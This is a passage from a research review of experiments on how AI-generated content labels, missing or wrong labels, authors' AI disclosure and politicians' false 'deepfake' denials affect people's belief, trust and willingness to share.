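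*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. The experiments compared communicators rather than labels, so they are only indirect evidence of what a correct label changes.

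*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes two studies that did find a loss of persuasiveness. In Ji and Zhang's study, an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell, and it fell more among participants who thought they were talking to a person.

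These results suggest that labels sometimes weaken persuasion a little and often don't weaken it measurably. Readers should not assume that seeing a label protects them. If an argument has changed their mind, they need to check its evidence whether or not they knew that a machine wrote it.

### Label wording and sharing

A label can describe how an item was made, or it can warn that the item may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The post had either no label or a small banner under the image. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main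 claim.

Every label lowered belief. The table shows five of them, measured in standard deviations against an unlabelled post.

| Content of the label | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Generated using AI | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| Reviewed by fact-checkers ("False") | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | −0.34 |

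The first three rows come from the first experiment and the last two from the second, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. Within the first experiment, "manipulated" lowered belief reliably more than "AI-generated", but the gap between "false" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In the first, all three labels that did not mention AI made people less willing to share. Learning how a post was made apparently gives people less reason not to share it than a warning does, perhaps because people share AI pictures for fun. In the headline experiments, an AI label also did not reliably reduce willingness to share, whereas a "False" label reduced it by about half a point on the six-point scale. About 60% of Altay and Gilardi's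 participants nonetheless expected AI labels to make them share less.

All these figures measure what people say they would do. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their results cannot show whether the AI label would also have lowered belief in a true claim illustrated with an AI image, though the headline experiments suggest it would. Participants in the image study said the "AI-generated" label was the most helpful for understanding how the image was made, which is the purpose of such a label. They also said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it contained no information about that.

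In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 students AI images with three kinds of label. The simplest said "AI-generated", the next added a description and the name of the AI model, and the fullest also warned that the image might not represent real events accurately. Students found the fullest label the clearest, but it didn't change how much they believed the images or how willing they were to share them. The subject of the picture mattered more, as students were less likely to believe images of scenes such as protests than images of mountains or animals. With so few students and only six AI images, the study could have missed modest effects of wording.

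For text, a label's effect depends on how it describes AI's role. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages marked "AI-generated" less credible than messages marked "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". This matches Altay and Gilardi's finding that milder definitions removed the penalty.

But mentioning a human contributor does not always help. SciComm Bites, a blog about research on science communication, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments for vaccination. Arguments credited to medical experts scored highest, and those credited to ChatGPT scored lowest. Arguments credited to both experts and AI did no better than those credited to ChatGPT. In the fallacy experiment, by contrast, participants treated "a human with AI assistance" much like "a human".

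The difference may be whether the label makes clear who was in charge. Participants in the fallacy experiment took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. A label that credits experts and AI jointly leaves readers to guess who was in charge, and in medicine they may guess cautiously.

### How far unnoticed labels explain null results

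A label cannot influence people who don't notice it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults read a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. For half of them, a sentence directly below the text identified ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, as the author. The note did not change how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text, or whether they intended to follow or share the advice. But when later asked whether the text had named its author, only 41.5% of those shown the note correctly identified the AI source.

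If the note affects only people who notice it, then

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice

The researchers chose their sample size to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Because 41.5% of participants noticed the note, the effect on them would have to be about 0.48 standard deviations (0.2 / 0.415) to produce that average, which is larger than any effect on belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found. The German result therefore shows that a small note under a text does little on average, but not that people who read the note ignored it.

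Comparing the people who noticed the note with everyone else would not isolate the effect of noticing it, because those who noticed tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition. Some people may also have read the note and forgotten it, since they rated the text and wrote a summary for a friend before being asked about it.

Inattention does not explain the persuasion result. Nearly everyone in that experiment knew and believed the label, and when Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who did not, the difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was still close to zero. The human label's advantage over the AI label grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance.

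Real feeds probably resemble the German experiment more than the American one. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted missing the banner even though they were looking at a single post. Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit found that only 60% of labels on Instagram were visible without tapping. If people noticed those visible labels at the German rate, only about a quarter would notice any given label. This is a rough illustration, since an image label and a line under a text may attract different amounts of attention. But it means that platforms could make correct labels considerably more effective just by putting them where people look.

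### What disclosure costs the person who makes it

Labels most strongly affect opinions of the author. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, people who learned that a chatbot had written the message rated the sender 1.37 standard deviations lower than people who heard nothing about its origin. The "AI-generated" label on misleading images lowered belief by a tenth as much. The comparison is loose because the first experiment measured opinions of a person and the second measured belief in a claim.

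*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this disclosure penalty. Participants consistently placed less trust in supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds that disclosed using AI than in those that said nothing. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as a departure from the proper way of doing the job. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

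The penalty also persisted when the researchers changed the wording of the disclosure and when disclosure was compulsory. In the headline experiments, by contrast, a milder description of AI's role removed the penalty. An explanation can reassure a reader that a headline is accurate, but it may not reassure a student who expected a professor to grade the work personally.

Being found out cost more trust than admitting AI use, which gives people some reason to be honest. Whether it gives them enough depends on the chance of being found out. Let D be the trust lost through disclosure, E the trust lost through exposure, and q the probability of exposure. A person who cares only about trust does better by staying silent whenever

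q × E < D

If authors lose twice as much trust when exposed as when they disclose, staying silent preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%. If they lose three times as much, the threshold is one in three. The formula assumes that a silent author who is never found out loses no trust, which is what happened in the email experiment when nobody had mentioned AI. For ordinary text, the chance of exposure is probably low, since few readers suspect AI unless something prompts them to, and fewer can prove it.

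People who disclose AI use even though it may count against them are likely to be those who value honesty, whose employer requires it, or who expect little harm from it. A legal duty to label changes the incentive mainly by making undisclosed use more likely to be exposed or the consequences of exposure worse. Readers can also help a little by remembering that someone who volunteers this information has shown some candour. Penalising that person more than someone who is equally likely to have used AI but said nothing rewards silence.

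### What to infer from a correct label

If a reader knows that an AI label is correct, the label largely settles where the item came from, although it may not show how much the AI did. In a feed where 20% of items are AI-made, the label raises the probability that the labeled item is AI-made from 20% to 100%.

The effect of a correct label on the probability that a claim is true depends on how often the AI-made and human-made claims in that feed are wrong. Suppose 20% of the claims in a feed are AI-made, and 15% of those are false, compared with 10% of the human-made ones. A reader who does not know a claim's origin should put the chance that it is false at 11%. Learning that it is AI-made raises this to 15%. If the AI-made claims come mostly from accounts that mass-produce fabricated stories and 40% of them are false, the chance rises from 16% to 40%. If the two error rates are the same,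 the label should not change the reader's estimate.

These rates are invented, but they help in judging the accuracy penalty. A label does not show which AI-made items are false, so a reader with no other information should lower their belief in all of them. Experimenters often treat the penalty as a mistake because it falls on true headlines as well as false ones, but such a reader cannot avoid that. The penalty becomes an error when it is larger than the real difference in reliability, or when the reader relies on the label instead of checking a claim they could have checked.

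Authenticity matters more for pictures. Once a correct label rules out the picture of the broken bridge as evidence, readers should return to what they believed before seeing it. If they thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a small earthquake had broken the bridge, that is still a sensible estimate.

A hotel review that describes a three-night stay is worth reading because the writer was there, so a correct label saying that AI invented the whole review removes most of its value. If a guest dictated the facts and AI tidied the sentences, the review is still a first-hand account. An argument about drug imports or basic income doesn't depend on the writer having witnessed anything, and readers can check its figures and reasoning in the same way whoever wrote it.

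## Reading a feed in which labels are missing or wrong

In real feeds, some AI posts are labeled, others aren't, and genuine photographs are occasionally labeled as AI. Readers therefore have to interpret missing labels as well as visible ones. Psychologists first studied this problem in fact-checking, where only some false stories receive a warning.

### Headlines without a warning

Inventing a story takes far less work than checking one, so fact-checkers can flag only a small share of false headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether putting warnings on some headlines makes the rest look verified. In 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half true and half false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the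 12 false headlines.

Participants rated 18.7% of the false headlines flagged with warnings as accurate, compared with 22.0% of false headlines in the group that saw no warnings. But in the group that saw warnings, belief in unflagged false headlines rose to 22.9%, and belief in true headlines rose from 53.0% to 54.2%. On the full rating scale, the rise for unflagged headlines was about a third of the size of the drop for flagged ones. This rise is known as the implied truth effect. Of the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

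A careful reasoner would also show this effect. Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability p of being true and believes that fact-checkers examine a share k of all headlines and flag every false one they examine. The probability that an unflagged headline is true is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − k))

If p and k are both 50%, the result is 67%. Pennycook and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model that allows for fact-checkers' mistakes. In their model, the effect disappears if fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they have verified, because an unmarked headline has then not been checked.

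A second experiment tested this remedy on 1,568 people who sometimes share political content online. The researchers explained that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of the headlines. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines and knew that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or true. This group would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on verified headlines, and was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

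Explaining the rule did not stop people from trusting unstamped headlines more. This was reasonable. The "FALSE" group saw 16 true headlines and four false ones without a stamp, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true. But it meant that people also trusted the four unchecked false headlines more.

### AI images without a label

AI labels could have the same side effect, which First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* calls a possible "implied un-manipulated effect". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts each, mostly on political subjects. Six posts contained news photographs of real events, and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

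One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated how sure they were that the event shown had happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

Labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the two wordings worked equally well. Ratings of unlabelled posts rose by 0.019 points (plausible range 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much. Participants averaged about 31 years old and were good at using the internet, and only four were 65 or older, so the result may not hold for older or less experienced users.

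Ratings of unlabelled genuine photographs rose by 0.024 points and those of unlabelled AI images by 0.011. The increase for AI images could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two increases. If larger studies confirm the difference, partial labelling would do less harm than its critics fear, because most of the extra belief would go to genuine photographs.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two much larger survey experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Seeing labels on some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe a post and less willing to share it, even when its claims were true.

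Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), however, found in *It Works When It Works* that seeing labelled AI images had an overall effect close to zero on whether people thought a human had created the unlabelled AI images they saw later. In their analysis, the labels made the unlabelled images look more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and these two effects cancelled out. This result is compatible with the German one, where the rise for unlabelled AI images was too small to distinguish from zero.

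Both influences can be reasonable. Suppose a reader assumes that 10% of a feed is AI-made, then sees enough labels to raise that estimate to 20%. If the platform labels 33% of AI posts and 1% of human-made ones, an unlabelled post has a 14.5% chance of being AI-made, as in the 1,000-post calculation earlier in the report. The missing label should lower the reader's suspicion of that post below 20%, but not back to the original 10%.

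### When a third of the labels are wrong

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested wrong labels as well as missing ones. Their 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. There were six posts for each combination of human-made or AI-made image and true or false claim. The table gives an example of each combination.

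| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made image | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | A previously unknown species has appeared in Chernobyl |
| AI-made image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

Because half of the claims with AI images were true, an AI label gave no information about whether a claim was true.

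One group saw no labels, and a second saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on all 12 AI images. A third group saw two mislabelled posts in each set of six, so eight of the 12 AI images and four of the 12 human-made images carried a label. The researchers told both labelled groups that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated.

The results mostly fit the idea that people use labels as a shortcut, treating a labelled post as false and an unlabelled one as true. They fit less well with the idea that labels help by making people think harder about every claim, or at least about labelled ones. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not.

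The next table shows how labels changed the share of correct judgments for each kind of post. The figures combine the two groups that saw labels. They are approximate values for a typical participant and post, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Kind of post | Correct in a feed without labels | Change in a feed with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | +3 points |
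| False claim, human-made image | 72% | −3 points |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | −5 points |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | +1 point (could be chance) |

The three-point loss on human-made images means labels made people more likely to believe a false story illustrated with a real photograph. Some participants may have assumed the platform labels all false content. Others may have focused so much on spotting AI that they overlooked older tricks, such as attaching a false caption to a real photograph. The effect may be specific to pictures, since Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover from AI labels on text headlines.

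On these estimates, labels help people catch more false posts only if more than about half of those posts use AI images. If 30 of every 100 false posts used AI images and 70 used real photographs, labels would lead a typical reader to reject about one more false post but accept about two others. This assumes the effects would be the same in a feed with a different mix of posts, which the experiment did not test.

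Labels also made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Their d' for this task, as opposed to recognising AI, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

People who doubt a true claim because its picture is labelled as AI-generated may be drawing on real experience. If they mostly see realistic AI images in hoaxes, they have some reason to treat the label as a warning. The researchers found too few true claims with AI images on the fact-checking sites they took posts from, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. That shortage may be partly because fact-checking sites collect more false posts than true ones. The label would become less useful as a warning if more honest publishers illustrated their stories with AI.

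The mislabelled group also followed the labels. A third of the AI images they saw had no label, and they rejected fewer of the false claims shown with AI images than the correctly labelled group did, and believed more of the true ones. This is the expected result if people respond to whatever label they see. The groups did not differ reliably on claims shown with human-made images. Participants weren't told how often the labels were wrong or which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how much they should trust the labels.

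### Suspecting errors without detecting them

After the main task, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked both labelled groups whether they had seen any labelling errors. The correctly labelled group had seen none.

| Error reported | Correctly labelled group | Mislabelled group |
|---|---|---|
| AI images without a label | 67.3% | 72.0% |
| Human-made images with an AI label | 48.9% | 52.8% |

Participants reported labeling errors almost as often when there were none as when there were some, and the small differences between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have suggested the answer. But the results also fit what is known about people's ability to spot AI images, since someone who often mistakes photographs for AI images will think labels are missing where none are needed. Participants suspected the labels were unreliable, but most could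 not tell which ones were wrong.

They relied on labels despite that suspicion. Labels, right or wrong, did not change how confident they were in their judgments. A calibrated reader who thought many labels were wrong would give each one less weight and feel less sure after relying on it.

People expect to react more strongly than this. In five group discussions before the survey, many of the 18 participants said that seeing mislabelled images would reduce their confidence in labels. One thought there had to be "like zero error". Most survey participants likewise expected users to lose trust even if errors were rare. Even so, 75.7% wanted the labels on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had affected their own answers at least somewhat. It seems that people can lose confidence in a labelling system and still use its labels when they have to decide quickly about a post.

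When asked which error was worse, 33.6% of respondents chose unlabelled AI images and 17.4% chose labels on human-made ones, while almost half considered them equally bad. For a reader, the worse error depends on what the feed contains. Wrongly labelling a genuine photograph as AI-made does more damage if the photograph is important evidence, and leaving an AI image unlabelled does more damage if it is a convincing fake.

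### Wrong labels on faces

A label that may be wrong would be harder to disregard if it changes how people see a picture, rather than only what they say about it. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They tracked the eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces, and measured their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The faces were labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, and some of the labels were wrong.

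The measured brain signals did not differ between real and AI-generated faces, but they varied with the labels. Faces with a wrong label produced a larger P3 than unlabelled faces. The P3 is a brain response that often appears when people revise their interpretation of something. People also glanced at labelled faces more often, and more briefly, than at unlabelled ones.

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the faces gave no reliable clue to their origin, which left viewers with "little basis for rejecting" a wrong label. They infer this from brain signals and eye movements, which do not show whether people believed the labels. But the researchers first had 169 people rate AI-generated faces and kept only those that raters reliably recognised as synthetic, so viewers in the second study may have had some basis for doubting a "Made by a human" label. A stronger P3 for wrong labels also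 suggests that viewers' brains registered some conflict between face and label. The study shows that labels affect how people look at a face, but it leaves open whether people can reject a wrong label.

*Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how a wrong label affects people's opinions. In it, 817 American adults evaluated professional-looking headshots, some of them real photographs and others AI-generated portraits of the same people. Either kind could appear with or without a notice that AI had made it, so some real photographs carried a false notice and some AI portraits carried none.

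Participants rated the AI portraits as higher in quality than the real photographs, but the notice lowered perceived quality. On average, neither the portrait's true origin nor the notice significantly changed how trustworthy or likeable the person seemed. The notice's effect was much milder than the disclosure penalty for emails, perhaps because people expect a headshot to be polished and few judge the sitter by who took the picture. A false label may harm a professional photographer more than the person pictured.

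People who thought they knew little about AI rated labelled images and the people in them lower, while those who thought they knew a lot rated both higher. These opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average for trustworthiness. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, so it needs repeating.

### Telling readers that labels can be wrong

Platforms could tell readers that labels are fallible. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, October 2026) described an experiment to test this. Participants imagine a social media platform that automatically labels AI content. Half are also told that the system can miss AI content and label human-made content as AI.

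There are no results yet on how people respond. Hazra and colleagues used the experiment, which one of them was still developing, to demonstrate a tool that finds flaws in survey designs by having language models play the participants. Only six people took the pilot, three in each half, which is too few to show how the warning changes judgments. The researchers also asked them to criticise each question. The simulated participants' answers can't replace human ones, and the researchers don't claim they can.

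The nearest evidence comes from the second headline experiment, where people knew that a quarter of the headlines were unchecked and still trusted the unstamped ones more, as they should have in that experiment. A good test of a warning about fallible labels would therefore need to measure whether people adjust their trust by the right amount. The right amount depends on the kind of error. In the 1,000-post example, raising the false-label rate from 1% to 5% cuts the chance that a labelled post is AI-made from 89% to 62%. A reader who learns only that "labels can be wrong" can't tell which figure applies and might ignore labels that are still strong evidence.

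Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on how people respond when a platform states its error rates. Such research would need separate error rates for AI content the platform fails to label, which mainly affects what a missing label means, and for false labels, which affect how much to trust a visible one.

### How much reassurance a missing label justifies

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labeling some posts raised the perceived authenticity of the unlabeled ones by 1.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Whether that is too much depends on how much AI content there is and how much of it is labeled. The table shows how much a missing label should raise the chance that a post is genuine, assuming 1% of human-made posts in real feeds carry false labels. For simplicity, "genuine" here means not made with AI.

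| Feed | Chance that any post is genuine | Chance that an unlabelled post is genuine | Justified rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German experiment: half the posts AI-made, half of those labelled | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 20% AI-made, 33% labelled | 80% | 85.5% | 5.5 points |
| 11% AI-made, 33% labelled | 89% | 92% | 3 points |
| 20% AI-made, no labels on any text | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The comparison is rough, because participants' ratings are not exactly probabilities and many participants had already formed a view of each picture. In the German experiment, someone who was 90% sure that a picture was genuine should have become only 95% sure, but even that 5-point rise is more than twice the average rise. A rise of 1.9 points from 50% would be right for a reader who thought the platform labelled about 7% of AI images. Participants could not have known that the true figure was 50%, and past experience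 of Instagram could easily have suggested a low one.

At the label coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for deepfakes on risky subjects, a rise of 3 to 5.5 points is justified, so an average reaction of 1.9 points is, if anything, too small. Almost any reassurance would be too much for plain text, which rarely carries labels, or on a platform that labels almost nothing.

Calibration can also be checked without assuming that readers know the coverage. Labels do not change how many posts in a feed are genuine, so a calibrated reader who already had a good idea of that number should lose as much belief in labelled posts, in total, as they gain in unlabelled ones. In the German experiment, belief fell by about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale for each of the three labelled images, or about 0.28 in total, and rose by 0.019 for each of the nine unlabelled posts, or 0.17 in total. In Pennycook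 and colleagues' first experiment, belief fell by a total of 0.19 across the six flagged headlines and rose by a total of 0.20 across the 18 unflagged ones. The implied truth effect was almost exactly as large as the warnings justified for headlines, and somewhat smaller than the labels justified for AI images.

Readers make a mistake when they treat reassurance about a post's origin as evidence that the post is accurate. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels did not indicate whether claims were true, so they should not have changed belief in any claim. But people accepted about 3 percentage points more of the false claims that came with human-made images.

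Outside the laboratory, a missing label may be slight evidence that a claim is accurate. Suppose that 10% of claims in a feed are false, that AI images illustrate 40% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, and that coverage is again 33% and the false-label rate 1%. A missing label then lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 9%. These rates are invented, but a missing label is weak evidence that a claim is true even when AI images are strongly linked to falsehood.

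A missing label is even less reassuring to a reader worried about deception, because people who set out to deceive tend to avoid or remove the signals that trigger labels. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and that 50 of those are meant to deceive. The platform labels 66 of the AI posts, including only two of the deceptive ones, and wrongly labels eight human-made posts. The chance that a post is a deceptive AI fake is 5% before the reader checks for a label, and 5.2% (48 of 926) once the reader sees that it has none. The chance rises slightly because the labels have mostly removed harmless AI posts from the unlabelled pool.

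## Judging a claim that genuine evidence is AI-made

Sometimes a recording is genuine, but the person it embarrasses says that AI made it. In a 2019 *California Law Review* article, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this lie the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person's denial sounds more plausible, so fakes can do harm even when they fool nobody.

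Politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating from 2012. That year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insults to women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

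*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) uses these two statements to distinguish two ways a false denial could work. Dastis spread uncertainty. Listeners who want to know the truth but can't tell which pictures to trust may believe the scandal a little less and forgive the politician a little more. Fouts rallied supporters by accusing opponents of releasing the tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, which gave loyal voters a reason to keep supporting him. If the theory is right, the first approach should work mainly on people without strong party ties, and the second on the politician's own side.

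### False denials of written reports and of video

Schiff and colleagues tested both approaches in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or issued a denial written by the researchers. The denial either spread uncertainty or blamed opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

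Denials raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. Averaged across the four experiments, denials that spread uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and those that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the report without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with about 32 to 34% of those who also read a denial.

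The same denials mostly failed when people had watched the scandal on video. In the first experiment, neither blaming opponents nor spreading uncertainty had a detectable effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment 21 months later, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while spreading uncertainty again had no detectable effect. The reason for the change is unclear. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, but the repeat also took place just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was high, and used participants from a different survey company.

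Video may be better evidence than a written report. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested 2,215 people on real and fabricated political speeches and found that they judged more accurately when they could hear and see the speaker than when they had only a transcript. But the denials in the scandal experiments also differed in wording. The politician called the written report false but called the video a deepfake, and to accept the second denial, the audience had to believe that somebody had gone to the trouble of making one.

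The results gave little support to the predictions about who would respond. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the other party. Spreading uncertainty worked no better on independents than on members of the politician's own party.

It is also unclear how much the denials worked by making people doubt the scandal. In three of the experiments, there was no reliable change in belief. In the fifth, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of people who saw no denial agreed, compared with 35 to 36% of those who read one. Some participants may have believed the report and still thought better of a politician who fought back against the media. The denials did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence.

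The third experiment did not show that politicians gain more by calling a true story misinformation than by flatly denying it. In it, 2,996 people read about a scandal followed by an apology, a flat denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, and the flat denial did better than the apology by about 0.05. The flat denial's advantage could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two denials. Flat denials may themselves have become more believable now that people know about fakes, but the experiment could not test this.

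Fact-checking helped in the second experiment, the only one that tested it. A denial that spread uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. When a fact-check rejecting the denial followed, support was about the same as if the politician had said nothing. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the denial's gain was less than half the average gain, so the fact-check had little to reverse. Participants also read the fact-check within moments of the denial, whereas real fact-checks often arrive days later, after the politician has repeated the claim.

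### A German experiment in which denying a video worked

Grohmann, Halle and Appel reached a different conclusion about video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurring their words. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician either apologised or said the video was a deepfake. The table shows the average ratings on two seven-point scales.

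| Rating | Politician | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | Texas | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability | Connecticut | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video looks manipulated | Texas | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video looks manipulated | Connecticut | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings averaged 1.22 points, or roughly one standard deviation. That is far larger than anything in the American experiments.

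Most of the gap probably has little to do with doubts about the video. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of it, about a sixth, came from participants' belief that the clip was manipulated. One obvious source of the rest is the apology, in which the politician admits to being drunk at work. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show whether the deepfake claim raised the ratings or the apology lowered them.

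The choice of comparison is therefore the most likely reason the two sets of results differ, but it can't be the only one. In the American experiment that used an apology, claiming misinformation still did better than apologizing, by 0.10, compared with an advantage of 0.17 over silence in the other experiments. Perhaps an apology for an offensive remark repairs some of the damage, while an apology for drunkenness mostly confirms that the politician is unreliable, which is close to what the German participants were rating.

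Grohmann and colleagues point to familiarity. Participants found half of the videos in the American experiments somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have met before. Almost no German participant could have been familiar with state politicians from Texas and Connecticut. Also, by 2024 deepfakes were in the news because of wars and the American election campaign. Consistent with this explanation, people who had just read the Texas politician's apology, which confirmed what the clip showed, still rated the video 4.09 for manipulation, where 4 means undecided.

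The sample is another limitation. Most participants were students, their average age was about 30, and none could vote for either politician. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but American voters loyal to a party might react differently. Neither set of experiments compared a denial, an apology and silence after the same video, which would separate these explanations.

### How far a denial should lower belief

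A denial is evidence, so Bayes' rule indicates how much weight it deserves. Suppose that people whom somebody has framed with a fake always deny it, and that people caught on a genuine recording deny it half the time. A denial is then half as likely if the recording is genuine, and the reader should halve the odds that it is genuine:

odds after denial = odds before × (share of guilty people who deny / share of framed people who deny)

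A reader who starts out 95% sure that a video is genuine has odds of 19 to 1. After a denial, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. A reader who starts out 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The last column of the table shows the results if 90% of guilty people deny.

| Belief that the video is genuine | After a denial, if half of guilty people deny | After a denial, if 90% of guilty people deny |
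|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 78% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% |

The middle column shows why denials have more effect as fakes become common. When convincing fakes are rare, a reader might start at 99%, and a denial lowers that by one percentage point. If common fakes have already reduced the starting belief to 80%, the same denial lowers it by 13 points. The effect peaks at a starting belief of about 59%, where a denial lowers belief by 17 points, and then shrinks because less belief is left to lose. By then the guilty person has already benefited from the spread of fakes, even without a denial.

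Under the same assumptions, guilty people gain more from lying as readers' starting belief that the video is genuine falls. If framed people always deny, anyone who says nothing must be guilty, so silence should make readers certain that the video is genuine. If readers start at 95%, a guilty person's denial lowers their belief to 90%, while silence raises it to 100%. If they start at 80%, a denial lowers it to 67%, and silence still raises it to 100%. As more guilty people notice this, more will deny, and the right-hand column then applies. If all of them denied, a denial would carry no information and readers should ignore it.

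A calibrated public would discount denials as they became routine, and part of the liar's dividend would disappear. Real audiences may be slower to learn. Participants in the experiments mostly read a single denial from a politician they would never hear from again. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that repeated claims may eventually lose their effect, or even backfire on the person making them, but their experiment did not test this.

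There is better evidence that starting beliefs fall. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 Americans a clip of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Some watched the original and others a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

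Among people who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who called it fake from 24% to 35%. The warning also made people who watched the original more likely to call it fake, and participants couldn't tell the two versions apart, so the increase doesn't mean they had spotted the deepfake. In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning again made people more inclined to think the clip was a deepfake.

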